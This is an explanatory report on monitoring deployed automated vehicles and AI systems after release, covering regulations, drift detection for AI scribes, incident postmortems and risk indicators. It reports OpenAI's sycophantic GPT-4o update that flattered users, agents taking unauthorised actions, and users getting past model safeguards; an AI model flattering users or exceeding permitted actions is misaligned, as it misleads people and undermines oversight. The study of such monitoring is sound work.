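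In the United States, manufacturers still certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's Standing General Order already requires companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants these reports to state how many miles were driven with the automated system engaged, whether the vehicle had left its ODD, and whether a remote assistant was involved. NHTSA is instead moving towards shorter reports. It has asked for permission to continue the scheme for three years with its own changes, which reduce paperwork and focus on safety-critical information. It is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may cover monitoring after deployment.

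### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's monitoring rules apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. They don't apply directly to the shuttles, because the Act leaves monitoring duties for motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law.

Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. The data can come from the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. The provider writes a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 72 specifies no indicators or thresholds, so the provider of the emergency-call software must decide how many urgent calls the system may rank too low.

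Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These are incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

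These deadlines are shorter than many investigations. The shuttle operator needed nearly a month of reviews just to verify its repair. Article 73 therefore lets a provider send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it also may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a model the morning after an incident and overwriting the old version could break this rule, even if the new version is safer.

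A provider may have to act on a breach even if no incident has occurred. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities immediately.

Most duties for high-risk systems are not yet in effect. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency-call triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. For medical devices, which have their own incident reporting, Article 73 will require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

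### The FDA and real-world performance

American medical device manufacturers have long had to report harm to the FDA. They have 30 calendar days after learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

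The FDA's rule on reporting malfunctions can prompt a report before anyone is hurt, but it suits a broken pump better than a model whose performance has drifted. If a program starts missing 10% of cancers instead of 4%, it is making more of the same errors it made when the FDA authorised it. No single missed cancer looks like a malfunction, and a hospital may not learn of the misses for years.

The FDA has no general threshold for such a decline. It can require monitoring for a particular device, and a manufacturer can commit to monitoring in a change control plan. In September 2025, without creating new duties, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices, including which metrics to use, how to detect drift and what should trigger a response.

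| Rules | Who measures | What triggers a report | How fast | Fixed performance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Manufacturer | Critical and significant occurrences, wider trends | Timely notice, short-term reports and periodic reports | None; draft guidance defines critical occurrences |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider, partly with deployers' data | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in some cases | None |
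| FDA device reporting | Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent | None in general |

All three leave the choice of performance thresholds largely to the company, and most of their urgent reporting deadlines start with an event. An operator that crosses its own threshold before anyone is hurt may therefore have no urgent duty to report it. The approval authority could close part of this gap by requiring the operator, as a condition of the shuttles' approval, to report every confirmed SPI breach within a fixed number of days, along with the exposure and the restriction it chose.

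## Monitoring language models and agents that have no fixed operating domain

The shuttle operator can tell when a vehicle has left its ODD because the ODD lists the permitted streets, speeds and weather. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose language model, because its users decide the task. One user may ask for a poem and the next for advice about chest pain. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk-management standards predate such systems and assume a narrow purpose. A model's capabilities also depend on its prompt and connected tools, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

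Correct answers are also harder to define. Whether a person crossed in front of the shuttle has one correct answer, but two doctors can write different good summaries of the same visit. A language model may also write a different summary each time it processes the same recording.

The system can also change without the deployer's knowledge. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with a hospital that uses an AI scribe, software that drafts a clinical note from a consultation. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, they report that vendors often don't announce updates, and that when they do, they give little explanation of what will change in the drafts.

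### Declaring a domain for one application

A deployer only has to monitor the tasks it uses the model for. For example, a clinic for joint diseases might buy an AI scribe and produce 2,000 notes a month (all the clinic's figures are illustrative). It could limit the scribe to drafting the patient's history for adults' follow-up visits in English, prohibit using it to order drugs, and require a clinician to check and sign every draft. The clinic can check most of these limits against its appointment system, much as the shuttle operator checks trips against a map.

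Declaring an operating domain is harder for a chatbot that accepts any question. A railway might limit its customer-service assistant to tickets and timetables, but another model would have to classify the topic of each question to enforce that limit, and that model would also make mistakes.

Within the declared domain, the clinic can derive indicators from claims as before:

| Indicator | Claim it tests | Threshold | Data source |
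|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from visits outside the domain | Staff use the scribe where the clinic tested it | 1 per 100 drafts | Appointment system |
| Drafts with a medication error | The scribe records medication correctly | 4 per 100 drafts | Sample compared with recordings |
| Signed notes with a medication error | Clinicians catch most of the scribe's errors | 5 per 1,000 signed notes | Sample compared with recordings |
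| Medication corrections by clinicians | Neither the drafts nor the checking has changed | Outside 2 to 3.5 per 100 drafts | Edit log |

The last indicator takes almost no effort to collect, but it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because fewer corrections can mean either that the drafts are better or that clinicians have stopped reading them closely. Zhou and colleagues mention the second possibility, automation bias, as one reason editing patterns shift.

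| Situation | Drafts with an error | Share of errors corrected | Drafts corrected | Signed notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 3% | 90% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Better drafts | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Less careful checking | 3% | 60% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The edit log looks the same in the last two rows, although six times as many errors reach patients' records in the last one. To find out whether the drafts have improved or the checking has got worse, staff could compare 500 signed notes with the recordings. They would expect one error in the first case and six in the second. Treating three or more errors as a sign of careless checking would lead them to the wrong conclusion less than one time in ten in either case.

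### How the measures themselves drift

Every common measure of a language model's quality can change in value or meaning even when the model stays the same.

| Measure | What can change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of recordings, rerun every week | New drugs and new kinds of visit make the set less typical | Add recent recordings and report old and new separately |
| Human review of a random sample | Reviewers become stricter or more lenient | Put some old notes in each batch and compare the verdicts |
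| Language model as judge | The provider replaces the model, or somebody edits its instructions | Rerun it on notes with known errors |
| Users' ratings | A redesigned screen changes who responds | Track the response rate and compare with a random sample |
| Edits and overrides | Clinicians check less carefully | Compare signed notes with recordings |

A fixed test set is the easiest of these to interpret, because a change in the score can't come from a change in the patients. But the scores are noisy. If every draft has a 90% chance of passing, a test on 200 recordings will usually give a result between 86% and 94%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87%, the clinic would need about 1,800 drafts before the change and 1,800 after it. It could get them by running each recording nine times before the change and nine times after.

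The most widespread practice, according to Zhou and colleagues, is to score a system's outputs, often with another language model as the judge. Suppose 5% of the scribe's drafts contain a serious error. The judge flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the good drafts, so it flags

5% × 80% + 95% × 2% = 5.9%

of all drafts. If the judge's provider then updates it and it wrongly flags 4% of good drafts, the total rises to 7.8%, and the clinic starts looking for a fault in the scribe that doesn't exist. The opposite mistake is worse. If the updated judge catches only half of the serious errors, the share of bad drafts can rise from 5% to about 8% while the judge still flags 5.9%.

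The clinic can detect both changes by rerunning the judge on notes that clinicians have already labelled. With 100 bad notes and 1,000 good ones, the original judge flags about 80 of the bad notes and 20 of the good ones. The first update would change these counts to 80 and 40, and the second to 50 and 20. With only 100 good notes, the first update would raise the number wrongly flagged from two to four, which could easily be chance.

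It also helps to use a dated version of the judge if the provider offers one, and to choose a judge that doesn't share a model with the scribe, so that one update can't change both. Zhou and colleagues retry failed requests to the judge instead of filling in a default answer, because the failure rate can change over time and look like drift.

### Anthropic's degraded responses

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the software that runs the company's language model, Claude, made some of its answers worse in August and early September 2025. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. In late August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into computer code. At about the same time, new code for choosing the next word triggered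 a compiler fault that could discard the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden that fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to investigate. It deployed the fix for the misrouted requests on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Privacy rules slowed the work because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported.

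The size of the first fault depends heavily on how one counts it:

| Measure | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, at first | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests, worst hour on 31 August | 16% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | About 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% |

When a request from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than the average suggests. If misrouting had lowered the quality score of each affected request by 20 points, the average over all requests would have dropped by only 0.16 points in the first weeks. An indicator such as the share of users with several bad answers in a row would have been more sensitive.

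Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems serving real users. It also added a test for unexpected characters before deployment and promised better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

These measures didn't prevent a similar episode in spring 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. This time the cause was in the product around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions after they had been idle for an hour, and told the model to keep its answers short. Users again complained while internal use and evaluations initially showed no problem. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations,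 one of which showed a 3% drop. None of the changes affected Anthropic's programming interface, so a deployer who tested the model through it would have found no problem. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a short initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

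Before the release, the results of automated evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were positive. Two days of early use, including user feedback, made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

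The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and the A/B test included the same kind of rating among its measures. The test was therefore a poor independent check, because a model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval. OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the problem, and acknowledges that ratings can favour agreeable answers.

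OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. Nearly all of this applies before release, and OpenAI says much less about what it would monitor afterwards.

OpenAI recognised the problem with its sycophantic update within three days, while Anthropic took several weeks to recognise its own problem. OpenAI's update reached everybody at once, whereas the first of Anthropic's faults initially affected less than 1% of requests. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check them against the internal data.

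### Betting on what has changed

Neither company had an indicator for the thing that went wrong. Zhou and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, describe the dilemma behind this. A narrow measure detects the change its designer expected and may miss others, while a broad one responds weakly to everything. An analyst could look at the data first and then choose the measure, but that normally invalidates any guarantee about false alarms. Their method allows the monitor to keep changing its measure by making it place a bet before each new observation. For the clinic, it would work like this:

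1. Set aside a small calibration set, such as 30 notes from before monitoring began.
2. Before the next note arrives, let the monitor study the earlier notes in the stream and guess what has changed. It expresses the guess as a rule that scores any note from 0 to 1.
3. Score the new note, and subtract the average score of the calibration notes. The result is the return, rₜ.
4. Update the running total, Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) × (1 + 0.5 × rₜ), starting from M₀ = 0.
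5. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a limit, such as 300.

The monitor chooses its rule without using the new note or the calibration set. So if nothing has changed, the return averages about zero whatever the rule, and the total grows by about 1 per note on average. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least about 300 notes. After a real change, if each return is 0.4, the total grows by a factor of at least 1.2 with every note and reaches 300 after 22 notes. The method extends the continuously valid tests described earlier to cases where nobody knows in advance what to measure.

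One version of the monitor bases its guesses on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text or image. Another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averages the two. Zhou and colleagues compared them with fixed monitors set to the same nominal false-alarm level.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors |
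|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | A real update by the vendor | Ensemble and embeddings |

In all four cases, the fastest adaptive monitor was faster than the practical fixed ones. For the restaurant reviews, even a fixed monitor with a written description of the true change was slow, which suggests that good indicators are hard to write even for someone who knows what will happen.

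The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated the scribe on 25 February 2026 and disclosed little except the date. The researchers used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after, and recorded how clinicians edited each draft. In one run, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%. The method selects questions because their answers have changed, so figures like these probably exaggerate the difference.

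Many of the rheumatologists said the update had improved the notes' structure and made medication details more precise. The monitor had mostly detected an improvement. The edits alone couldn't have shown this, because careless clinicians also delete less. The hospital's AI team found the questions more useful than an unexplained alarm because they helped the team decide where to look.

The language-model version cost a median of $13.59 for each simulated stream of clinical notes, which is cheap compared with a clinician's time. It can't raise an alarm during a starting period, which was 75 notes here. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set. In simulations, 30 examples were enough, but 10 were too few when the target was an average of 10,000 observations between false alarms. Zhou and colleagues tested unchanged streams of reviews and photographs only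 with the versions that don't use a language model, and they argue from the design that the result also applies to the version that does. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same, and they warn that providers may switch versions or hardware without notice.

### Counting what agents do

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by sending messages or changing records. Its actions leave a log, so an operator can count some failures with a simple program. Suppose the clinic adds an agent that books follow-up appointments and has a list of permitted actions. Opening the record of a patient unrelated to the task would be an unauthorised action.

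| Month | Tasks | Actions per task | Unauthorised actions | Per 1,000 tasks | Per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Second, with longer tasks | 4,000 | 20 | 48 | 12 | 0.6 |

In the second month, each booking exposes patients to four times as many violations, although the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step. The rate per action helps an engineer see whether the agent has changed, while the rate per task better reflects the risk to patients. The rate per task is also easy to distort. If a software update began to log every booking as four tasks, the rate per task would fall from 12 back to 3 with no change in the agent's behavior.

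The total doesn't show how the violations are distributed across tasks. If one task got stuck and repeated the same forbidden step 40 times, at most nine tasks account for all 48 violations. The clinic should therefore also count the tasks with at least one violation.

Many tasks may give the agent no chance to break a rule. If only 200 of the 4,000 tasks in the first month involved a record it shouldn't open, 12 violations in separate tasks would be a failure rate of 6% among those 200. The rate across all tasks could then double just because a new department sends more tasks of that kind.

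The clinic should also count attempted violations separately from completed ones. If engineers tighten the software that blocks forbidden actions, completed violations fall, but the agent may try just as often. A rise in blocked attempts is a leading indicator, because patients' safety then depends more on the block. Staff still have to review a random sample of whole tasks, because the log can't identify a permitted action that is wrong for the task, such as cancelling the wrong patient's appointment.

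### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

Developers of the most capable models also monitor for severe misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), companies have begun to set capability thresholds that trigger more scrutiny and stronger safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact version with two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work.

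Each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. In the researchers' fictional example, once a model reaches 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark, its developer must have a specified level of information security, to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Crossing the risk threshold means that the developer must now meet the control threshold, not that a safety claim has failed, as it would with an SPI. If the developer can't meet the control threshold, Campos and colleagues want it to stop development until it can.

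The two belong together because a control that was good enough at release can become inadequate without getting any worse. Suppose a developer tolerates one successful misuse a year and expects 1,000 attempts, of which 2% would succeed with the model's help if it had no safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 19 of the 20 attempts that would otherwise succeed, or 95%. If new tools raise the success rate to 10%, the safeguards must stop 99 of 100. They must also stop 99% if the success rate stays at 2% but the number of attempts rises to 5,000.

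For this reason, Campos and colleagues ask developers to keep measuring both kinds of indicator after release, and to track outside changes such as criminals' growing use of language models. One control indicator they suggest is the number of interactions per month in which a user gets past the safeguards. This number would rise with ordinary growth in traffic because it isn't divided by total interactions. They concede that it is still difficult to link a benchmark score to a probability of real damage.

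Published frameworks are much less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. The criteria follow the framework of Campos and colleagues, and both papers come from SaferAI, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's own proposal. The scores also cover written commitments, which may differ from what companies do.

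The pairing depends on companies defining how much risk they would accept, which is one of their weakest points. All twelve scored below 25% on it, and their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds to use instead. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't work out whether safeguards that stop 95% of attempts are good enough.

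## How a set of indicators can fail, and how to test it

By relying on nine indicators, the shuttle operator claims that if the shuttles become unsafe, at least one indicator will cross its threshold early enough for staff to act. This claim can be false like any other in the safety case, so Ratiu and colleagues write it out as an argument with three branches, covering how an operator defines its indicators, how it collects and analyses breaches, and how it responds. They then list eleven ways the branches could fail, which they call challenge claims.

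### The eleven challenges

Four of the challenges concern coverage. In an open and changing environment, there may be no sufficient set of indicators. An indicator may detect too few violations of its claim, as the overall miss rate does for people in wheelchairs. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators will predict losses. A safety case can also be so large that important parts of it have no indicator. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* finds many published ways to derive indicators but no rigorous process. Denney and Pai outline a formal notion of consistency between a set of indicators and the safety case, but checking it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both.

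Another four failures concern analysis. Warnings may come too late for anyone to act before a loss, or staff may not find the cause quickly or precisely enough. They may overlook a change in the system because they can't work out how the breaches are related, and any extra data they collect may not help them choose better indicators.

The last three failures concern the response. It may be late or ineffective, the restrictions may be too mild, and the revised indicators may be no better than the old ones.

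A restriction on Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, proved too mild in 2023. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes incidents that August in which Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Halving a fleet halves the expected number of incidents but doesn't make any single car safer. It also didn't address how a car behaves after hitting somebody, a hazard that the August incidents had not involved.

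### Indicators that monitor the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs", which are monitors for signs that one of the challenges has come true.

| Failure | The meta-SPI raises an alarm when |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator is in breach |
| Coverage | An indicator for a high-level claim is in breach, but none below it is |
| Analysis | An indicator crosses its threshold again before staff have analysed the last breach |
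| Analysis | Staff find no conclusive cause for a breach |
| Analysis | Low-level breaches continue, and neither their correlations nor extra data explain them |
| Response | The same indicator crosses its threshold again after a response |
| Response | High-level breaches still come as a surprise after the operator has revised the low-level indicators |
| Response | Breaches continue despite restrictions on operation |

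The first meta-SPI would raise an alarm if a shuttle hit a pedestrian and no leading indicator had been breached beforehand. The operator has to decide in advance which indicators should be breached before such a collision, because otherwise the test is too easy to pass. With 20 independent indicators tested at the 5% level, nearly two in three collisions would follow at least one breach, even if the indicators had nothing to do with collisions. If the operator names only three indicators, such as camera misses, joint misses and close passes, that share drops to 14%.

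This meta-SPI is also slow, because a fleet that drives 8,000 km a month and has one collision per million kilometres goes about ten years between collisions. The second meta-SPI can raise an alarm much sooner. If the laser scanners deteriorated, for example, joint misses could exceed their limit while camera misses stayed within theirs. A high-level indicator would then be in breach when the one below it wasn't. The operator could conclude that its list lacks an indicator for the scanner, such as the share of people whom the camera found and the scanner missed.

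The third detects a backlog. If a new breach of the limit on emergency stops occurs every two weeks and engineers need three weeks to analyse each one, they will have analysed only 8 of 12 breaches after 24 weeks. Ratiu and colleagues regard this as a sign that the safety team is saturated and call for immediate contingency measures. The operator might slow the shuttles until the engineers catch up.

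The sixth meta-SPI would raise an alarm if camera misses crossed their ceiling again after the depot returned to nightly lens cleaning. The violations that Austin's school buses recorded after Waymo's software update would also have triggered it. But a second breach can have a new cause, so staff need to check whether the old fault has returned before concluding that the repair failed.

Ratiu and colleagues call their list incomplete and leave its validation to future work. No later test of the meta-SPIs appears to have been published. Herd and Heinemann describe them but test a different method. Three of the four researchers who proposed the meta-SPIs have since studied the related question of how to judge the quality of challenges to a safety case. Their paper, *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), used about 170 challenges written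 by a language model to two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two experts had rated how well each challenge stated the flaw, its location and the reason for it.

The experts agreed only weakly. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given in the cruise-control challenges, they agreed 56% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The researchers trained classifiers that reproduced the experts' ratings fairly well, but this doesn't show that a highly rated challenge describes a real weakness. If experts disagree this much about individual challenges, another team might have come up with a different set of eleven.

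An operator can also test its indicators by creating harmless faults. Engineers could add artificial haze to a copy of one week's recordings, mix the clips into the review queue without telling the reviewers, and measure how long the alarm takes to go off. If it goes off in time in eight out of ten such drills, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 44% to 97%, so a few drills can't prove that an indicator is good, though they can reveal a bad one. Drills also test only for faults that somebody has thought of.

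### Do leading indicators predict harm?

According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 includes a clause on using additional data to validate and improve the predictive power of SPIs. This is necessary because the link between leading indicators and harm is often assumed. Perren and colleagues conceded that they had assumed this link for the indicators they proposed for Britain.

In the SHRP2 study of human drivers, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. This is evidence that short distances accompany crashes, but the shuttle operator needs to know whether more collisions will follow a quarter with twice as many close passes. Drivers often follow closely without crashing, so an indicator that distinguishes dangerous moments well can still be a poor predictor of the number of future crashes.

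Testing whether close passes predict collisions takes a lot of data. Suppose an operator divides its driving into two equal halves, one with many close passes and one with few, and the true collision rate is twice as high in the first half. The operator would need about 70 collisions in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At one collision per million kilometres, the shuttle fleet would take more than 700 years to record that many. Waymo has had enough injury crashes to attempt such a comparison, but a small operator would have to pool its data with others or use a larger fleet's result.

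Hard braking is especially difficult to interpret. A shuttle may brake hard because it detected somebody late, or because a child ran into the road and braking hard was the right response. Hard braking can also cause crashes. US regulators investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard inappropriately and were involved in rear-end collisions. They closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall.

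A study cited by the California State Assembly found that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This may reflect unnecessary braking, but a share of crashes isn't a crash rate. Suppose a fleet has 10 rear-end crashes and 20 others a year. If better software prevents 13 of the others, the rear-end share rises from 33% to 59%, although the number of rear-end crashes stays the same.

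The relation between near misses and crashes can also change with the ODD, or with the traffic inside it. Suppose the shuttles have 100 close passes per million crossings both by day and at night. One in 1,000 close passes leads to a collision by day, but one in 200 does at night, because people see the shuttle later and have less time to step back. With 10% of crossings at night, the fleet has 0.14 collisions per million crossings. When the longer evening service raises the night share to 30%, the collision rate rises by 57% to 0.22, while the rate of close passes stays the same. An operator who relied on the ratio of collisions to close passes measured before the change would now underestimate the danger.

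A new ODD can even reverse the relation between an indicator and risk. If the approver extended the shuttles' ODD to snow, the count of braking events above 5 metres per second squared would probably fall on snowy days, because tyres on packed snow usually can't slow a vehicle that quickly. The operator would record less hard braking on the days when the shuttles had the most trouble stopping. The operator therefore has to check the relation again in the new conditions, and should treat the old thresholds as guesses until it has enough data.

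### When an indicator becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If a depot manager's bonus depends on recording few dirty lenses, the manager can earn it by cleaning more lenses or by inspecting fewer.

California's disengagement reports show how hard it is to interpret an indicator when companies know that others will use it to compare them. Under the state's rules for automated vehicles, a company with a testing permit had to report each year how far its cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often that mode disengaged. According to the State Assembly, a disengagement occurred when autonomous mode was deactivated after the technology failed or because safety required it, such as when a test driver had to take over immediately.

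The press used these reports to rank companies. Waymo had the lowest rate for 2017, with 63 disengagements in 352,545 miles, or about one every 5,600 miles, according to The Drive's *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars Shortcomings*. The DMV asked eight companies, including Waymo, to clarify their reports for that year. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, accused them of hiding behind technical jargon. The request shows that the reports were unclear, but not that the companies intended them to be.

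Even clear reports would not have made the rates comparable, because the rates also depend on where each company drives. Suppose two companies have identical systems that disengage once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles on quiet roads. If one company does 90% of its driving downtown and the other does 10% there, the first would report about 90 disengagements per 100,000 miles and the second about 15.

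The companies also had to judge which interventions counted. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, a broader definition than the State Assembly's. A company that read the rule narrowly would have reported fewer disengagements than one that reported every precautionary deactivation.

A company could also have lowered its disengagement rate by telling test drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Some situations would then have resolved without a takeover and gone uncounted, while others would have become more dangerous. There is no proof that companies did this, but an outsider could not have ruled it out from the rate alone. The reports were more useful for studying why disengagements happen, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges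 of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used them to build an initial classification of causes.

California replaced disengagement reports in rules adopted on 28 April 2026, some of which it is phasing in. According to the State Assembly, companies must now report:

- system failures in which a test driver had to take over;
- vehicle immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely;
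- hard braking during testing, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph;
- the total distance driven.

According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters wanted reports of system failures instead of disengagements, partly because reporting routine deactivations was a burden. The DMV argues that the narrower reports give it a clearer picture of safety. It can also now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, so it no longer has to choose between suspending a permit and negotiating a voluntary reduction (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

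The immobilisation reports fill a gap, because disengagement reports covered only vehicles under a testing permit and the DMV learned about stranded cars from social media and the news. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. The new reports must include how long a car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. The DMV can also use the total distance driven to calculate rates, although these will still depend on where each company drives.

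Companies can still influence the new measures. If a test driver takes over because the car has misjudged a cyclist, the company decides whether the misjudgement was a system failure. Under the State Assembly's wording, a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes wouldn't count as immobilised if it then continued by itself after advice from a remote assistant.

The hard-braking rule requires a company to report an event if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Software that never braked harder than 4.9 metres per second squared would produce no reports, yet from 35 mph the car would need only about half a metre more to stop than it would at 5. A regulator could detect such tuning by asking for the whole distribution of braking rates, which would show a cluster just below 5.

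Pairing indicators helps when the same trick would improve one and worsen the other. Gentler braking reduces the number of hard-braking events but makes close passes more likely. The operator, or preferably someone independent, also has to check the raw recordings. In October 2023, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the collision before the part where the car dragged the pedestrian.

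### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulties people face when they monitor AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216 in total, although the report gives the total as more than 250.

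The attendees' main complaint about methods was the lack of trusted standards. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others asked how to establish a baseline, how far a system may deviate from it before somebody must act, and what to do after an alarm. The shuttle operator could derive its ceilings from a safety case, but an office that has bought a general-purpose assistant may not have one.

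The second group of gaps concerns visibility. A company that builds on another company's model often can't see what data went into it or how it has changed, while the developer may not know how customers use the model. Attendees also said companies have little reason to share incident reports. They described pressure to release products quickly and customers who don't want to pay extra for monitoring. Both attendees and papers mentioned the cost of computing and staff, and the difficulty of finding qualified people. One attendee warned that an organisation without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

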